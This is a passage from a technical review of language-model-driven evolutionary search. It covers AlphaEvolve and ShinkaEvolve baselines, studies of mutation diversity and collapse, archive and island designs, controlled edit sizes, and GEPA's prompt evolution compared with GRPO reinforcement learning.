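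Hints that help one method can hurt another. With ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt, independent sampling's score fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling's from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's writers had seen ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes and added advice to prevent them. When given a function that computes the best radii exactly, independent sampling reached ShinkaEvolve's record with 1,000 samples. If only one method in a comparison receives expert knowledge, the benefit of that knowledge can therefore be mistaken for an advantage of the search.

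The amount of that work varies. Georgiev and colleagues usually prepared a problem for AlphaEvolve in a few hours or less, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide the system to valid solutions.

The way people formulate a problem can matter even more than hints. The uncertainty inequality limits how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both have their last negative values. AlphaEvolve searched only bell curves multiplied by a certain kind of polynomial with three adjustable coefficients, and lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. All three $20 searches found the same value with this formulation. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more terms in the polynomial and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. On the same budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines now reached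 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

They also restricted the search space of other problems. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods packed the square to the same total of 2.514. When the minimum overlap problem allowed functions with only ten steps, all three again reached the same bound. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the search space limits how good a result can be, and that simple and complex methods reach that limit about equally well. This is convincing for small spaces. But an ordinary numerical optimizer can handle a problem with three unknown numbers, so a tie there is little evidence of which method would win on a harder one. On the kissing number, none of their methods came near the known upper bound.

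### The case for evolution

AlphaEvolve's ablations are one reply to Gideoni and colleagues, and *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) is another. CodeEvolve is an open-source system whose islands hold both programs and prompts. In most steps, it chooses a program by rank and shows the model that program's recent ancestors, which encourages small refinements. In the other steps, a second model rewrites the prompt and CodeEvolve hides the ancestors, which leaves the first model freer to try something new. In both kinds of step, CodeEvolve also shows the first model a few other programs, called inspirations. When progress stalls, it rewrites prompts more often.

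Assumpção and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B to compare the full system with a simpler evolutionary loop and with no evolution, in three runs each. The full system had the best average on every benchmark. It was the only one of the three to beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles, and the simpler loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it on 26 circles. The system also beat AlphaEvolve on 32 circles when its prompts included inspirations without ancestors, but not when they included only ancestors, so varied examples seem to have helped more than the history of one line of programs.

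The strength of the model may explain part of the disagreement. In a matched comparison using Qwen3-Coder-30B, ShinkaEvolve's best result in three runs was 2.616 for 26 circles, and its average was 2.476. Independent sampling with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 2.632 in Gideoni and colleagues' test, so a good model can make up for having no evolutionary loop. CodeEvolve averaged 2.636 even with Qwen3-Coder-30B, so a good loop can also make up for a weaker model. The ablations that favor evolution used Qwen3-Coder-30B or Gemini 2.0, while the baselines that rival it used Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the tasks and budgets also differed, so the disagreement can't be attributed to the model alone.

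Another weakness of the challenge is that Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because testing all three methods already cost more than $70 each time. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show how much a single run can mislead. They ran three other evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 steps per run. On circle packing, the leading system's expected score was 2.614 from one run and 2.636 from the best of 40. On a Heilbronn problem, which asks for points that form no small triangles, AdaEvolve led on single runs, but EvoX led on the best of 40. Luck in ShinkaEvolve's single runs could have helped either side. For instance, its one run on circle packing reached the record, but in the separate test of hints, only one of three runs with a plain description did.

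Oved and colleagues also found that restarting a search often works better than continuing it. On a task of scheduling requests to language models, with a tenth of the full budget, OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps, while EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps. Sequential sampling restarts every ten generations, so some of its success may come from restarts that a single ShinkaEvolve run doesn't get.

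The budgets were small too. ShinkaEvolve could write 500 to 800 programs for $20. AlphaEvolve probably had a far larger budget, and it did much better than all three on the kissing number and sums and differences problems. Evolution might need a longer run to show its value. Gideoni and colleagues respond that ShinkaEvolve's own circle-packing run cost only about $12. They also cite a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

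*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that the two baselines don't consistently surpass both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any field, and reports that they did worse in the three fields it tested. This is a fair correction to anyone who reads "competitive" as "better". But the paper's own method is also simple, so it gives little support to complicated systems.

Prompts that contain earlier programs are longer, so generating a fixed number of programs costs more with this feedback than without it. A budget in dollars accounts for this difference. For the same reason, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) repeats the comparison with independent sampling at equal token cost.

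### When feedback should help

A simple calculation shows why both sides can have good evidence. Suppose that a solution needs k improvements and that each answer from the model adds the next one with probability p. A single answer contains all of them with probability pᵏ, so repeated sampling takes 1/pᵏ attempts on average. A search that keeps each improvement as soon as it appears takes k/p attempts. The probabilities here are invented:

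| Improvements needed (k) | Chance of each (p) | Repeated sampling | Keeping each improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 8 attempts | 6 attempts |
| 15 | 0.1 | 10¹⁵ attempts | 150 attempts |
| 15 | 0.9 | 5 attempts | 17 attempts |

Repeated sampling and this simple search hardly differ when there are three improvements to find and each is fairly likely to appear in an answer. With 15 unlikely improvements, repeated sampling has almost no chance of finding them all in one answer. With 15 very likely ones, it beats the search, because one answer often contains all 15 and the search adds only one at a time. A real search can add several at once, so it wouldn't fall so far behind.

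The search can keep an improvement only if it raises the score. If the score rises only after every third improvement, the search needs 1/p³ attempts for each rise. In the second row of the table, that would increase the total number of attempts from 150 to 5,000. The matrix-multiplication evaluator avoided this problem by counting how many random starts reached the best result, so a program could improve its score without breaking a record. Georgiev and colleagues did something similar for the problem of arranging cylinders so that they all touch. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than the obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch.

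This account fits much of the evidence. The matrix-multiplication program took 15 mutations, and repeated sampling from the starting program did badly on that task. For circle packing, a single answer can contain a complete method, such as a sensible starting arrangement followed by a standard numerical optimizer. The program then does most of the searching itself, with up to five minutes to run in Gideoni and colleagues' test, so the model has little left to learn from earlier attempts.

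The kissing number problem fits less well. Gideoni and colleagues expected iteration to help there, because a model's first answer tends to list the spheres directly instead of extending known constructions. But sequential sampling did no better than independent sampling, possibly because it shows the model earlier programs without favoring the good ones, so it can easily lose an improvement. Random choice also greatly worsened Jiang and colleagues' search. Feedback can also make a search worse. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may have lost on the programming contests because each step builds on earlier ones, which can commit it to a poor approach.

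### Stronger models

A better model raises p, which benefits repeated sampling the most. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model mostly received a single prompt per problem. It thus made progress on about one problem in eleven, generally without a search program to store its attempts, score them and return them to the model.

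A model given a single prompt can still try an approach, find a mistake and start over many times before it answers. Most of the results took an average of about three hours of computing time, according to Free Press Journal, which leaves time for this. Some of the iteration that AlphaEvolve does between model calls can now happen within one call. This approach also suits proofs better than evolution does, because a half-finished proof has no obvious score to improve.

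An outside evaluator remains useful where it can measure something the model can't work out by reasoning. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix-multiplication routine for training Gemini, scoring each candidate by its running time on Google's chips. The fastest way to divide the work depends on the chip's memory, the surrounding operations and details of the compiler. After a few days of automated trials, AlphaEvolve found a rule for dividing the work that made the routine 23% faster on average than the rule Google's engineers had designed.

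## What the operator does: mutation chains without selection and search trajectories with it

Selection can hide much of what a mutation operator does. If a model keeps writing the same few programs, the search discards the repeats and the final score reflects only the improvements. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) therefore studied the operator outside a search in *Mutation Without Variation*. They had a model edit a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit without scoring it.

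### Three hundred edits without selection

The programs steer an agent through a grid and use a small language with only a few commands. A program can test whether the next cell in some direction is empty or contains a wall, a hazard or a resource. It can move forward, turn left or right, or do nothing. IF and WHILE work as in other languages, PROGN runs two statements in order, and AND, OR and NOT combine tests. This program turns left at a wall and otherwise moves forward:

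```
IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)
```

Gurkan and colleagues reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the program's structure and replaces the details with general labels. The skeleton of this program is `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`, where PRED stands for any test, DIR any direction and ACTION any action. A program that turns right at the wall has the same skeleton, and so do 178 others that the experiment's rules allow.

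At each step, the model received the current program, the rules of the language and a one-line instruction such as "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." The prompt contained no scores and no earlier programs. If the model's answer broke the rules, it tried again. Gurkan and colleagues got 50 wordings of the instruction from ChatGPT and ran each from three starting programs, giving 150 chains. Most of the work used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model.

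For comparison, they ran 150 chains with subtree mutation, the usual genetic-programming operator that replaces a random part of a program with random code. They limited how deeply the code could nest so that the random programs couldn't stay different just by growing.

The random chains each visited about 270 distinct programs and 143 skeletons. A typical model chain visited about 10 skeletons. Of the model chains, 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons, so over 93% of the 300 edits in each of those chains led to a skeleton that the chain had already visited.

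The 93% includes edits that keep the current skeleton, which count as returns to it. One example is changing a left turn to a right turn, a reasonable response to a request for a small change. About half of the random edits also led to an old skeleton. Part of the gap comes from the size of the edits, because subtree mutation makes large changes by design.

The counts of whole programs are harder to explain away. The medium-sized starting program allows 44 single-word changes that leave its skeleton intact. Yet with one wording, which asked for "small changes", 300 edits from that program produced only eight distinct programs.

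Cycles of two programs were common. With the program above, such a cycle would look like this (the step numbers are invented):

```
Step 101:  IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT,  MOVE_FORWARD)
Step 102:  IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD)
Step 103:  IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT,  MOVE_FORWARD)
```

The model receives only the current program, so it has no way to detect that it is undoing its last edit. If it swaps the turn 99% of the time in both directions, the chain will stay in this cycle for about 100 edits on average. One chain that Gurkan and colleagues show spent most of its 300 edits alternating between two programs. Others stayed among a few similar programs for dozens of edits, jumped to a different group and got stuck again. Random mutation has no memory either, but it spreads its probability over so many edits that it rarely picks the one that undoes the last.

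### The effect of wording and model

Gurkan and colleagues then ran 30 chains with each of four wordings, all from the same starting program. These are the averages:

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications. | 269 | 140 |
| Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications. | 52 | 6 |
| Produce a program that has been slightly restructured. | 44 | 16 |
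| Generate a program with a small mutation applied. | 52 | 1.7 |

The word "exploratory" was enough to make the model about as varied as random mutation. But most of the 50 wordings led to rapid convergence, and it was hard to predict the exceptions. From the smallest starting program, asking for "structural changes" gave 124 distinct programs, while asking for a change "to the existing structure" gave 28. These comparisons are rough because they rest on one chain per wording. For example, the "exploratory" wording averaged 269 programs over 30 chains, but its single chain from the same starting program in the first experiment visited only 162.

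The choice of model mattered at least as much. Of the seven models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced the least variety, with as few as 6 programs and a single skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced the most, with up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons, more than the random operator. Reasoning also increased variety in the two models that Gurkan and colleagues tested with and without it. They ran only one chain per model and wording, so the ranking is tentative, but the GPT-5 Mini result shows that language models don't always converge. Most of the models were small, and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

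The experiment also compares only the text of programs, and whether two programs share a skeleton doesn't determine whether they behave alike. Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for languages like Python, which models have learned far better than the one tested here.

### What good optimizers have in common

Zhang and colleagues studied the operator in a search with selection. The eight tasks were to find routes through 30 and 60 cities, prompts for summarizing and for simplifying text, formulas for two oscillators, and bin-packing rules for two datasets. They ran each of 15 models twice on each task, for 30 generations per run, which produced about 72,000 candidates.

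DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average score after the first generation, 56.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, but finished at 75.3, while a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral went from 51.0 to 81.6, the best final average of all. To find out what distinguished the better searches, Zhang and colleagues measured four properties:

- Novelty is the distance from a new candidate to the most similar earlier one. For routes, the distance is the share of city-to-city links that differ.
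- The breakthrough rate is the fraction of generations that improve on the best score so far.
- The local refinement rate is the fraction of valid new candidates that score higher than the parents in their prompt.
- The parent-child distance is the average distance between new candidates and those parents.

If the best score so far is 15, a candidate that scores 12 and whose parents scored 10 and 11 counts as a refinement but not a breakthrough.

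On its own, novelty explained only about 0.1% of the variation in final scores within a task, compared with 10% for starting ability and 20% for the breakthrough rate. The comparison favors the breakthrough rate, however, because that measure partly restates the result it is meant to predict. A search can only reach a high score by improving on its best candidate.

The local refinement rate is more informative because it describes single edits. Zhang and colleagues first predicted the final score from starting ability and parent-child distance, and then added the refinement rate:

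| | Without refinement rate | With refinement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of starting ability | 0.233 | 0.144 |
| Coefficient of parent-child distance | −0.329 | −0.024 |
| Coefficient of local refinement rate | | 0.528 |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.204 | 0.367 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations, so among models with the same starting ability and typical edit size, one whose refinement rate is one standard deviation higher tends to finish about half a standard deviation higher. Larger edits were associated with worse results, but this association disappeared after controlling for refinement rate. This suggests that large edits hurt results mainly because they improved on their parents less often. Almost two-thirds of the variation in results remains unexplained.

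Successful searches also tended to concentrate on a shrinking region of similar candidates, while searches with weak models kept drifting between distant ones. Novelty was associated with more breakthroughs only when a generation's candidates were close together. New candidates therefore seem more useful when they are variations on a good solution than when they are far from it.

These are correlations, so Zhang and colleagues also tried an intervention. They paired a model that refined well with one that refined poorly but had similar starting ability, and had the poor refiner write a growing fraction of the candidates. On the 60-city routes and on bin packing, the final score fell sharply as that fraction grew, and so did the refinement rate. The decline was weaker and less regular for summarization prompts. They acknowledge that swapping the model changes more than the refinement rate,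 since the second model may also reason or explore differently. Georgiev and colleagues had found that adding a cheap model sometimes helped AlphaEvolve. The two results are compatible if that cheap model refined reasonably well, and price predicted refinement poorly in Zhang and colleagues' rankings.

Randomness in the model's choice of words didn't explain the pattern either. In another test with two Mistral models at eight sampling temperatures, settings with higher refinement rates also gave better routes, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.92. For oscillator formulas the correlations were 0.49 and 0.32, which could be due to chance with only eight settings.

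The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and all are far behind those of late 2026. When the weakest models produced a candidate very unlike its parents, it was often bad. A current model might make large changes that work, so novelty could be a better sign than it was here.

### Why the same habit can help and hurt

Gurkan and colleagues treat a lack of variety as a danger, while Zhang and colleagues found that variety didn't help. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between their tasks. The model's bias toward familiar forms makes small, sensible edits likely, which helps when the population already contains a good route that needs two links changed. But it also makes the model unlikely ever to propose the best solution if that solution has a structure the population lacks.

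Zhang and colleagues' tasks mostly reward refinement. A route is always an ordering of the same cities, so the search can't discover a new kind of structure, and the bin-packing searches started from standard rules. Their results also don't favor an operator that barely changes anything, since an exact copy of a parent never counts as a refinement.

Selection also changes the effect of a two-step cycle. Suppose a model tends to turn program A into B and B back into A, and A scores higher. A search that always edits its best program will reject B and edit A again, most likely producing B. The search no longer alternates between the two programs, but it may evaluate B many times before a less likely edit produces a program that scores higher than A. It then edits that program, and the model's most likely edit may produce a program the search hasn't tried.

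Something like this happens in real searches. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX on mathematical and programming-contest problems. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier, and this happened throughout nearly every run. Some of this repetition is surely harmless, because restoring a line can be the right response to a failed edit. But a model that sees only a few earlier programs will also retry ideas that have already failed.

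Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits into nine types, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 200. The most common type, adjusting a numerical setting, was less likely to raise the score than the rarer edits that changed a program's overall design. Attempting only redesigns would not necessarily have worked better, because the models may have redesigned programs mainly where a redesign looked promising.

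The runs also progressed less steadily than Zhang and colleagues' account of good optimizers would suggest. Most of the 100 steps in a run went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. The typical final program was only six edits from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems.

Newer models show the same narrowing at the level of ideas. In *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) distinguish a candidate from its principle, the design idea that it shares with similar candidates. For code that runs on graphics processors, one principle is to split the work into parallel blocks and merge the partial results. Dozens of programs can follow it with different block sizes. Ran and colleagues write the proposal distribution as

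q(x | H) = Σₚ P(p | H) q(x | p, H)

where H is the history of the search, P(p | H) is the probability that the model uses principle p, and q(x | p, H) is the probability of candidate x under that principle. A search can go on producing new candidates after P(p | H) has settled on one principle.

They looked for this in 161 runs on three problems: designing molecules, choosing a few nodes to represent a network, and speeding up code for graphics processors. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Strong evidence of collapse required three things:

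- The best result was well below a known solution.
- Progress had almost stopped with at least 30% of the budget unspent.
- The best candidates shared very few principles.

For molecules, the number of principles is an effective count based on how often each molecular framework occurs. If 49 of the 50 best molecules share a framework and the other has a different one, the effective count is 1.1. The cutoff was 3.

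By these criteria, 55% of the runs showed strong evidence of collapse, and another 23% showed weaker evidence. Ran and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves. Their reference molecule was also the best from 100 earlier runs, which a single run would usually miss, although they allowed for a sizable shortfall. More importantly, they examined only the candidates the search had kept, and keeping only the best narrows any population, even with random mutation. The experiment had no random operator for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the narrowing came from the model.

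### Adding variety to the search

Ran and colleagues tried to prevent collapse in 65 further molecular runs by raising the sampling temperature, combining several models or letting the model search the web. These changes did little. About 74% of the runs still showed evidence of collapse, and 54% showed strong evidence. Telling the model the principle behind a known, better solution improved some runs but not others. A model can fail to develop a good idea even when given one, perhaps because its first attempt at the idea scores worse than the refined candidates already in the population.

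Removing repeats seems more effective. On circle packing, Lange and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve's filter for near-duplicates clearly beat accepting every proposal, and that having a language model judge the borderline cases added little. The filter directly reduces the waste from two-step cycles by keeping the search from evaluating the same idea again.

Lange and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the parent program. Always editing the best program gave fast early progress that then plateaued, while their weighted choice among good and rarely used programs continued to produce improvements.

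An archive preserves variety on a larger scale. Evolution through Large Models kept the best robot of each shape, and FunSearch's islands kept separate populations. The best recent tests of such methods have found no consistent benefit. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, compared 30 versions of the search loop on three mathematical problems, using four open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and 3.1 million model outputs in total. Their baseline always edited the best program so far. They added features one at a time until the search resembled OpenEvolve, with a diversity archive, extra programs in the prompt and several islands.

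To rank the versions, Gupta and colleagues took the best of five runs on each of the 12 combinations of model and problem. They then calculated how often these results would beat five baseline runs on at least seven of the 12. The full OpenEvolve-style searches had the lowest figure, 3%. The highest was 91%, for a version that edited the best program 80% of the time and otherwise a program drawn at random from the entire history, which is a simple way to leave a dead end. But with 30 versions, one could easily look good by luck, and this advantage was no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

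In *Loreley*, Chen (2026) tested an archive with newer models on a realistic task, speeding up the compression library Zstandard. The experiment compared an archive of varied versions, a search that always edited the current best, and independent edits of the original code. Each method had seven runs of 48 attempts. The average gains in compression speed were 0.82% with the archive, 0.96% with the current best and 0.50% with independent edits. Neither difference between the archive and the other two methods was statistically significant.

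The archive worked as intended, since four of its seven winners descended from versions that a single-survivor search would have dropped. But keeping those versions did not lead to better results within 48 attempts. A longer search might have benefited more, because keeping an archive sacrifices some early progress to preserve alternatives.

*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes a clear counterexample, a system that invents new input variables for prediction models and gives each family of transformations its own island. Merging the islands into a single population did more harm than any other change in the ablation, because the search collapsed toward a few dominant kinds of transformation. Dividing the population at random didn't work as well as dividing it by family. Islands may help more when they force the model to work on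 different ideas than when they run the same search several times. However, this is one system tested by its own developers, on a task whose ready-made families suit the method unusually well.

A varied archive may also fail to produce varied output if everything in it reflects the same mistaken idea. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) reports that, with the small model Qwen3-8B, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve stagnated and did worse than generating programs directly. It proposes updating the model's weights during the search, as ThetaEvolve does.

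### Controlling the size of an edit

Classical mutation operators have a setting for how much they change, which a language model has to be given in its instructions. Yin, Kononova and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models*, prompted models to improve an optimization algorithm by changing 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of its code. GPT-3.5 Turbo made large changes whatever percentage the prompt requested. GPT-4o came fairly close to the requested percentage, especially when the prompt specified how many lines it could change.

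Yin and colleagues then randomly chose how many lines to change in each edit, with the probability of changing α lines proportional to α^−1.5. Changing one line is about 32 times as likely as changing ten, so most edits are refinements but a few are large enough to produce a new structure. With GPT-4o, this made the search improve faster.

Counting lines is a crude way to measure change, though, because reversing one comparison can alter nearly everything a program does, and a complete rewrite may leave its behavior the same. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) trained a model to control the change in behavior instead. Their candidates are trading rules that give signals to enter or leave a position each hour. They measure the size of an edit as the fraction of hours in which the old and new rules give different signals on the same historical prices.

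Siper and colleagues made training examples by damaging successful trading programs step by step with random edits that lowered their scores. They reversed these sequences to get pairs in which the second program scored higher than the first, with a measured distance between them. A separate model described each program in plain English. They then trained Qwen3-8B to turn the first description into the second, given a requested amount of change (low, medium or high), and to translate descriptions into runnable code.

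A second round of training used pairs of children from the same parent. It made the model more likely to write the child whose measured change was closer to the request.

After both rounds of training, the amount of change followed the request closely, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.31 after the first round. For a model whose training examples lacked the labels "low", "medium" and "high", adding them to the prompt had almost no effect, with a correlation of 0.02. The share of edits that adjusted a numerical setting fell from 86% with a low request to under 1% with a high one, where the model instead replaced indicators, reversed comparisons or rebuilt parts of the rule.

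Siper and colleagues ran 252 searches of 1,000 evaluations each, 36 for each of seven operators. Four of the operators are shown here. The score is the Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's returns with their variability. Search progress is the area under the curve of the best score so far, so fast improvement and a high final score both increase it.

| Operator | Search progress | Average score on later, unseen prices |
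|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | −109 | −0.22 |
| Random edits to the code | 570 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B after the first round | 528 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B after both rounds | 751 | 0.45 |

The untrained model did far worse than random edits, so a language model isn't automatically the better operator. The random operator was carefully designed, and the untrained model had to write in an unfamiliar programming language. After both rounds of training, the model searched much more efficiently than the random operator. Its edits also seriously lowered a rule's score less often, in 9% of cases compared with 14%.

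The training examples all led from worse programs to better ones, so the model learned something about what makes a good trading rule as well as how to control the size of an edit. The second round is a cleaner test of control because children were chosen by the size of the change alone. It raised search progress by 42%, even though the searches requested low, medium and high changes at random rather than adapting the size to their progress. But on later prices, the rules found after the second round scored slightly lower on average than those found after the first.

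## GEPA: evolving prompts from written feedback, compared with reinforcement learning

A wrong answer can come from a misread question, a search that missed the right document, or a correct result in the wrong format, and it scores 0 in each case. OPRO's optimizer can't determine the cause from that score. Yang and colleagues found that showing it problems the model got wrong using its instructions worked no better than showing it random ones. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) gives the model a record of each attempt and written feedback from the evaluator. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this search, with a frozen model, beat reinforcement learning on five of six tasks and needed far fewer trials.

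### One round of the search

GEPA can improve systems that use several prompts. For example, the system for HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, has to find every Wikipedia article needed to check a claim. It searches up to three times, using two prompts that write search queries and two that summarize the results. A candidate is the full set of prompts, and a round changes one of them:

1. GEPA picks a candidate from its pool and runs it on three training examples, recording the inputs, reasoning and outputs of each step.
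2. The evaluator scores each run and adds feedback. For HoVer, this is a list of the correct articles that the system found and those it missed.
3. A language model reads one of the prompts with these records and the feedback, and writes a new version.
4. GEPA runs the new candidate on the same three examples and discards it unless the score improves.
5. If the candidate passes, GEPA runs it on a larger validation set, stores its score on every example and adds it to the pool.

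In the third step, the model has instructions to diagnose failures, work out a detailed description of the task, include any specialist facts from the examples and feedback, and keep any general strategy that worked. A rewrite can therefore help by describing the task better, even if the model has misjudged why the old prompt failed.

GEPA chooses which candidate to rewrite from a Pareto set, which here means the candidates that have the best score on at least one validation example. In this invented case, the pool holds four candidates and the validation set has four examples:

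| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.0** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.8 | **0.8** | **0.9** | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | **0.9** | 0.70 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

D doesn't lead on any example, so GEPA won't rewrite it, even though its average is higher than A's. B leads on two examples and has a 50% chance of being the next parent, while A and C each have a 25% chance. A may contain a trick for the first example that B lacks, and a rewrite of A might extend that trick to other examples. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns B, the candidate with the highest average.

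Agrawal and colleagues compared the Pareto rule with two simpler ones on four tasks. The Pareto rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four. Gupta and colleagues found no such benefit from variety in program search. The results may differ because GEPA's pool keeps prompts that each did best at something, whereas an archive of varied programs can include many that are merely different.

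### The comparison with GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model attempts the same problem several times, and attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more probable and the others less so. If 3 of 12 attempts succeed and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 12 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

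Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA and GRPO to improve systems built on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per task, where a rollout is one run of the system on one example.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
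| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's average is about 6 points higher than GRPO's, and over 90% of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, GEPA leads by an average of 0.7 points. The small differences on IFBench and LiveBench-Math could easily be due to chance, and so could GRPO's win on AIME, which has only 30 problems.

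Both tasks with large gains require the system to search for documents, and GEPA's feedback identifies the ones it missed, while GRPO received only the reward. But the feedback can't explain the whole gap, because MIPROv2, a prompt optimizer that chooses instructions and worked examples by their scores, also beat GRPO, by 12 points on HotpotQA and 9 on HoVer. Better prompts evidently helped a lot on these tasks, with or without written feedback, and the GRPO run achieved little of the possible improvement.

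GRPO had a budget of 3 to 13 times as many rollouts as GEPA, but its training run was still modest. For the systems with several prompts, Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The run lasted 500 steps, each with 12 attempts at four problems, and the researchers tried several training settings by hand. They accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If those are training steps, the trained weights changed only 25 times.

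Agrawal and colleagues checked one of these choices by training all the weights on a shorter version of the HoVer system, and GEPA's lead was about the same. They did not test whether GRPO would catch up in a much longer run, so their results don't establish the best performance either method can reach. The comparison used only 45 to 150 training examples per task. It shows that GEPA improves quickly on little data, which is useful when each rollout is slow or expensive.

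GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score after only 243 to 1,179 rollouts, most of them used for validation. On one task it used just six training rollouts, three with the old prompt and three with the new one, which is enough for a single rewrite.

GEPA also works with models whose weights are private. With GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the average over the same six tasks by 12.2 points. Two other optimizers, TextGrad and Trace, gained 6.1 and 3.3 points with the same written feedback and similar budgets. MIPROv2, which searches using scores, gained 5.6 points, more than Trace, so written feedback doesn't by itself guarantee a better search.

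### What a paragraph adds to a number

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. If a system succeeds 1% of the time, one result carries 0.08 bits on average. Naming one missing article out of a million carries about 20 bits. Most of that information is useless for the next claim, which needs different articles. But if the missing article is usually about a person mentioned in the first article, a model can infer this from a few examples and write it into the prompt as a rule. GRPO would have to sample the same behavior by chance and reinforce it over many attempts.

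The difference is greatest when every attempt fails. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to find a path between two points in a network, a task at which it almost never succeeded. Reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps. With the addition of GEPA, which used feedback on where each path went wrong, rewards began to rise around step 50. GEPA's first prompts solved only a few problems, but those successes were enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

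Feedback can also bring in knowledge from outside the model. In another of Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o wrote code for an unfamiliar AMD chip, and the feedback included passages from technical manuals, selected according to the error messages. The original system's code used 4% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, and a single prompt evolved by GEPA raised this to 27%. Letting the original system look up the manuals itself raised the average from 4% to only 16%.

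Program search allows a cleaner test of feedback because everything else can stay the same. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) added a record of past edits to AdaEvolve, an evolutionary system like those in the AlphaEvolve comparisons. Ordinary code compared each new program with its parent and recorded which functions and constants changed and how each measurement changed. The programs ranked search results on 12 datasets. With the record, the search reached AdaEvolve's final score on ten of them, typically using about a third of the budget, and the final programs scored 7.2% higher on unseen queries. They also used a third more tokens per query, since the score didn't penalize token use.

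According to an ablation, the gains came partly from the links between edits and results and partly from showing the model more measurements. The method did no better than existing ones on circle packing, where there is less to disentangle. The record consists of facts that code can check, so the model doesn't have to diagnose what an earlier edit did.

### Wrong diagnoses and textual gradients

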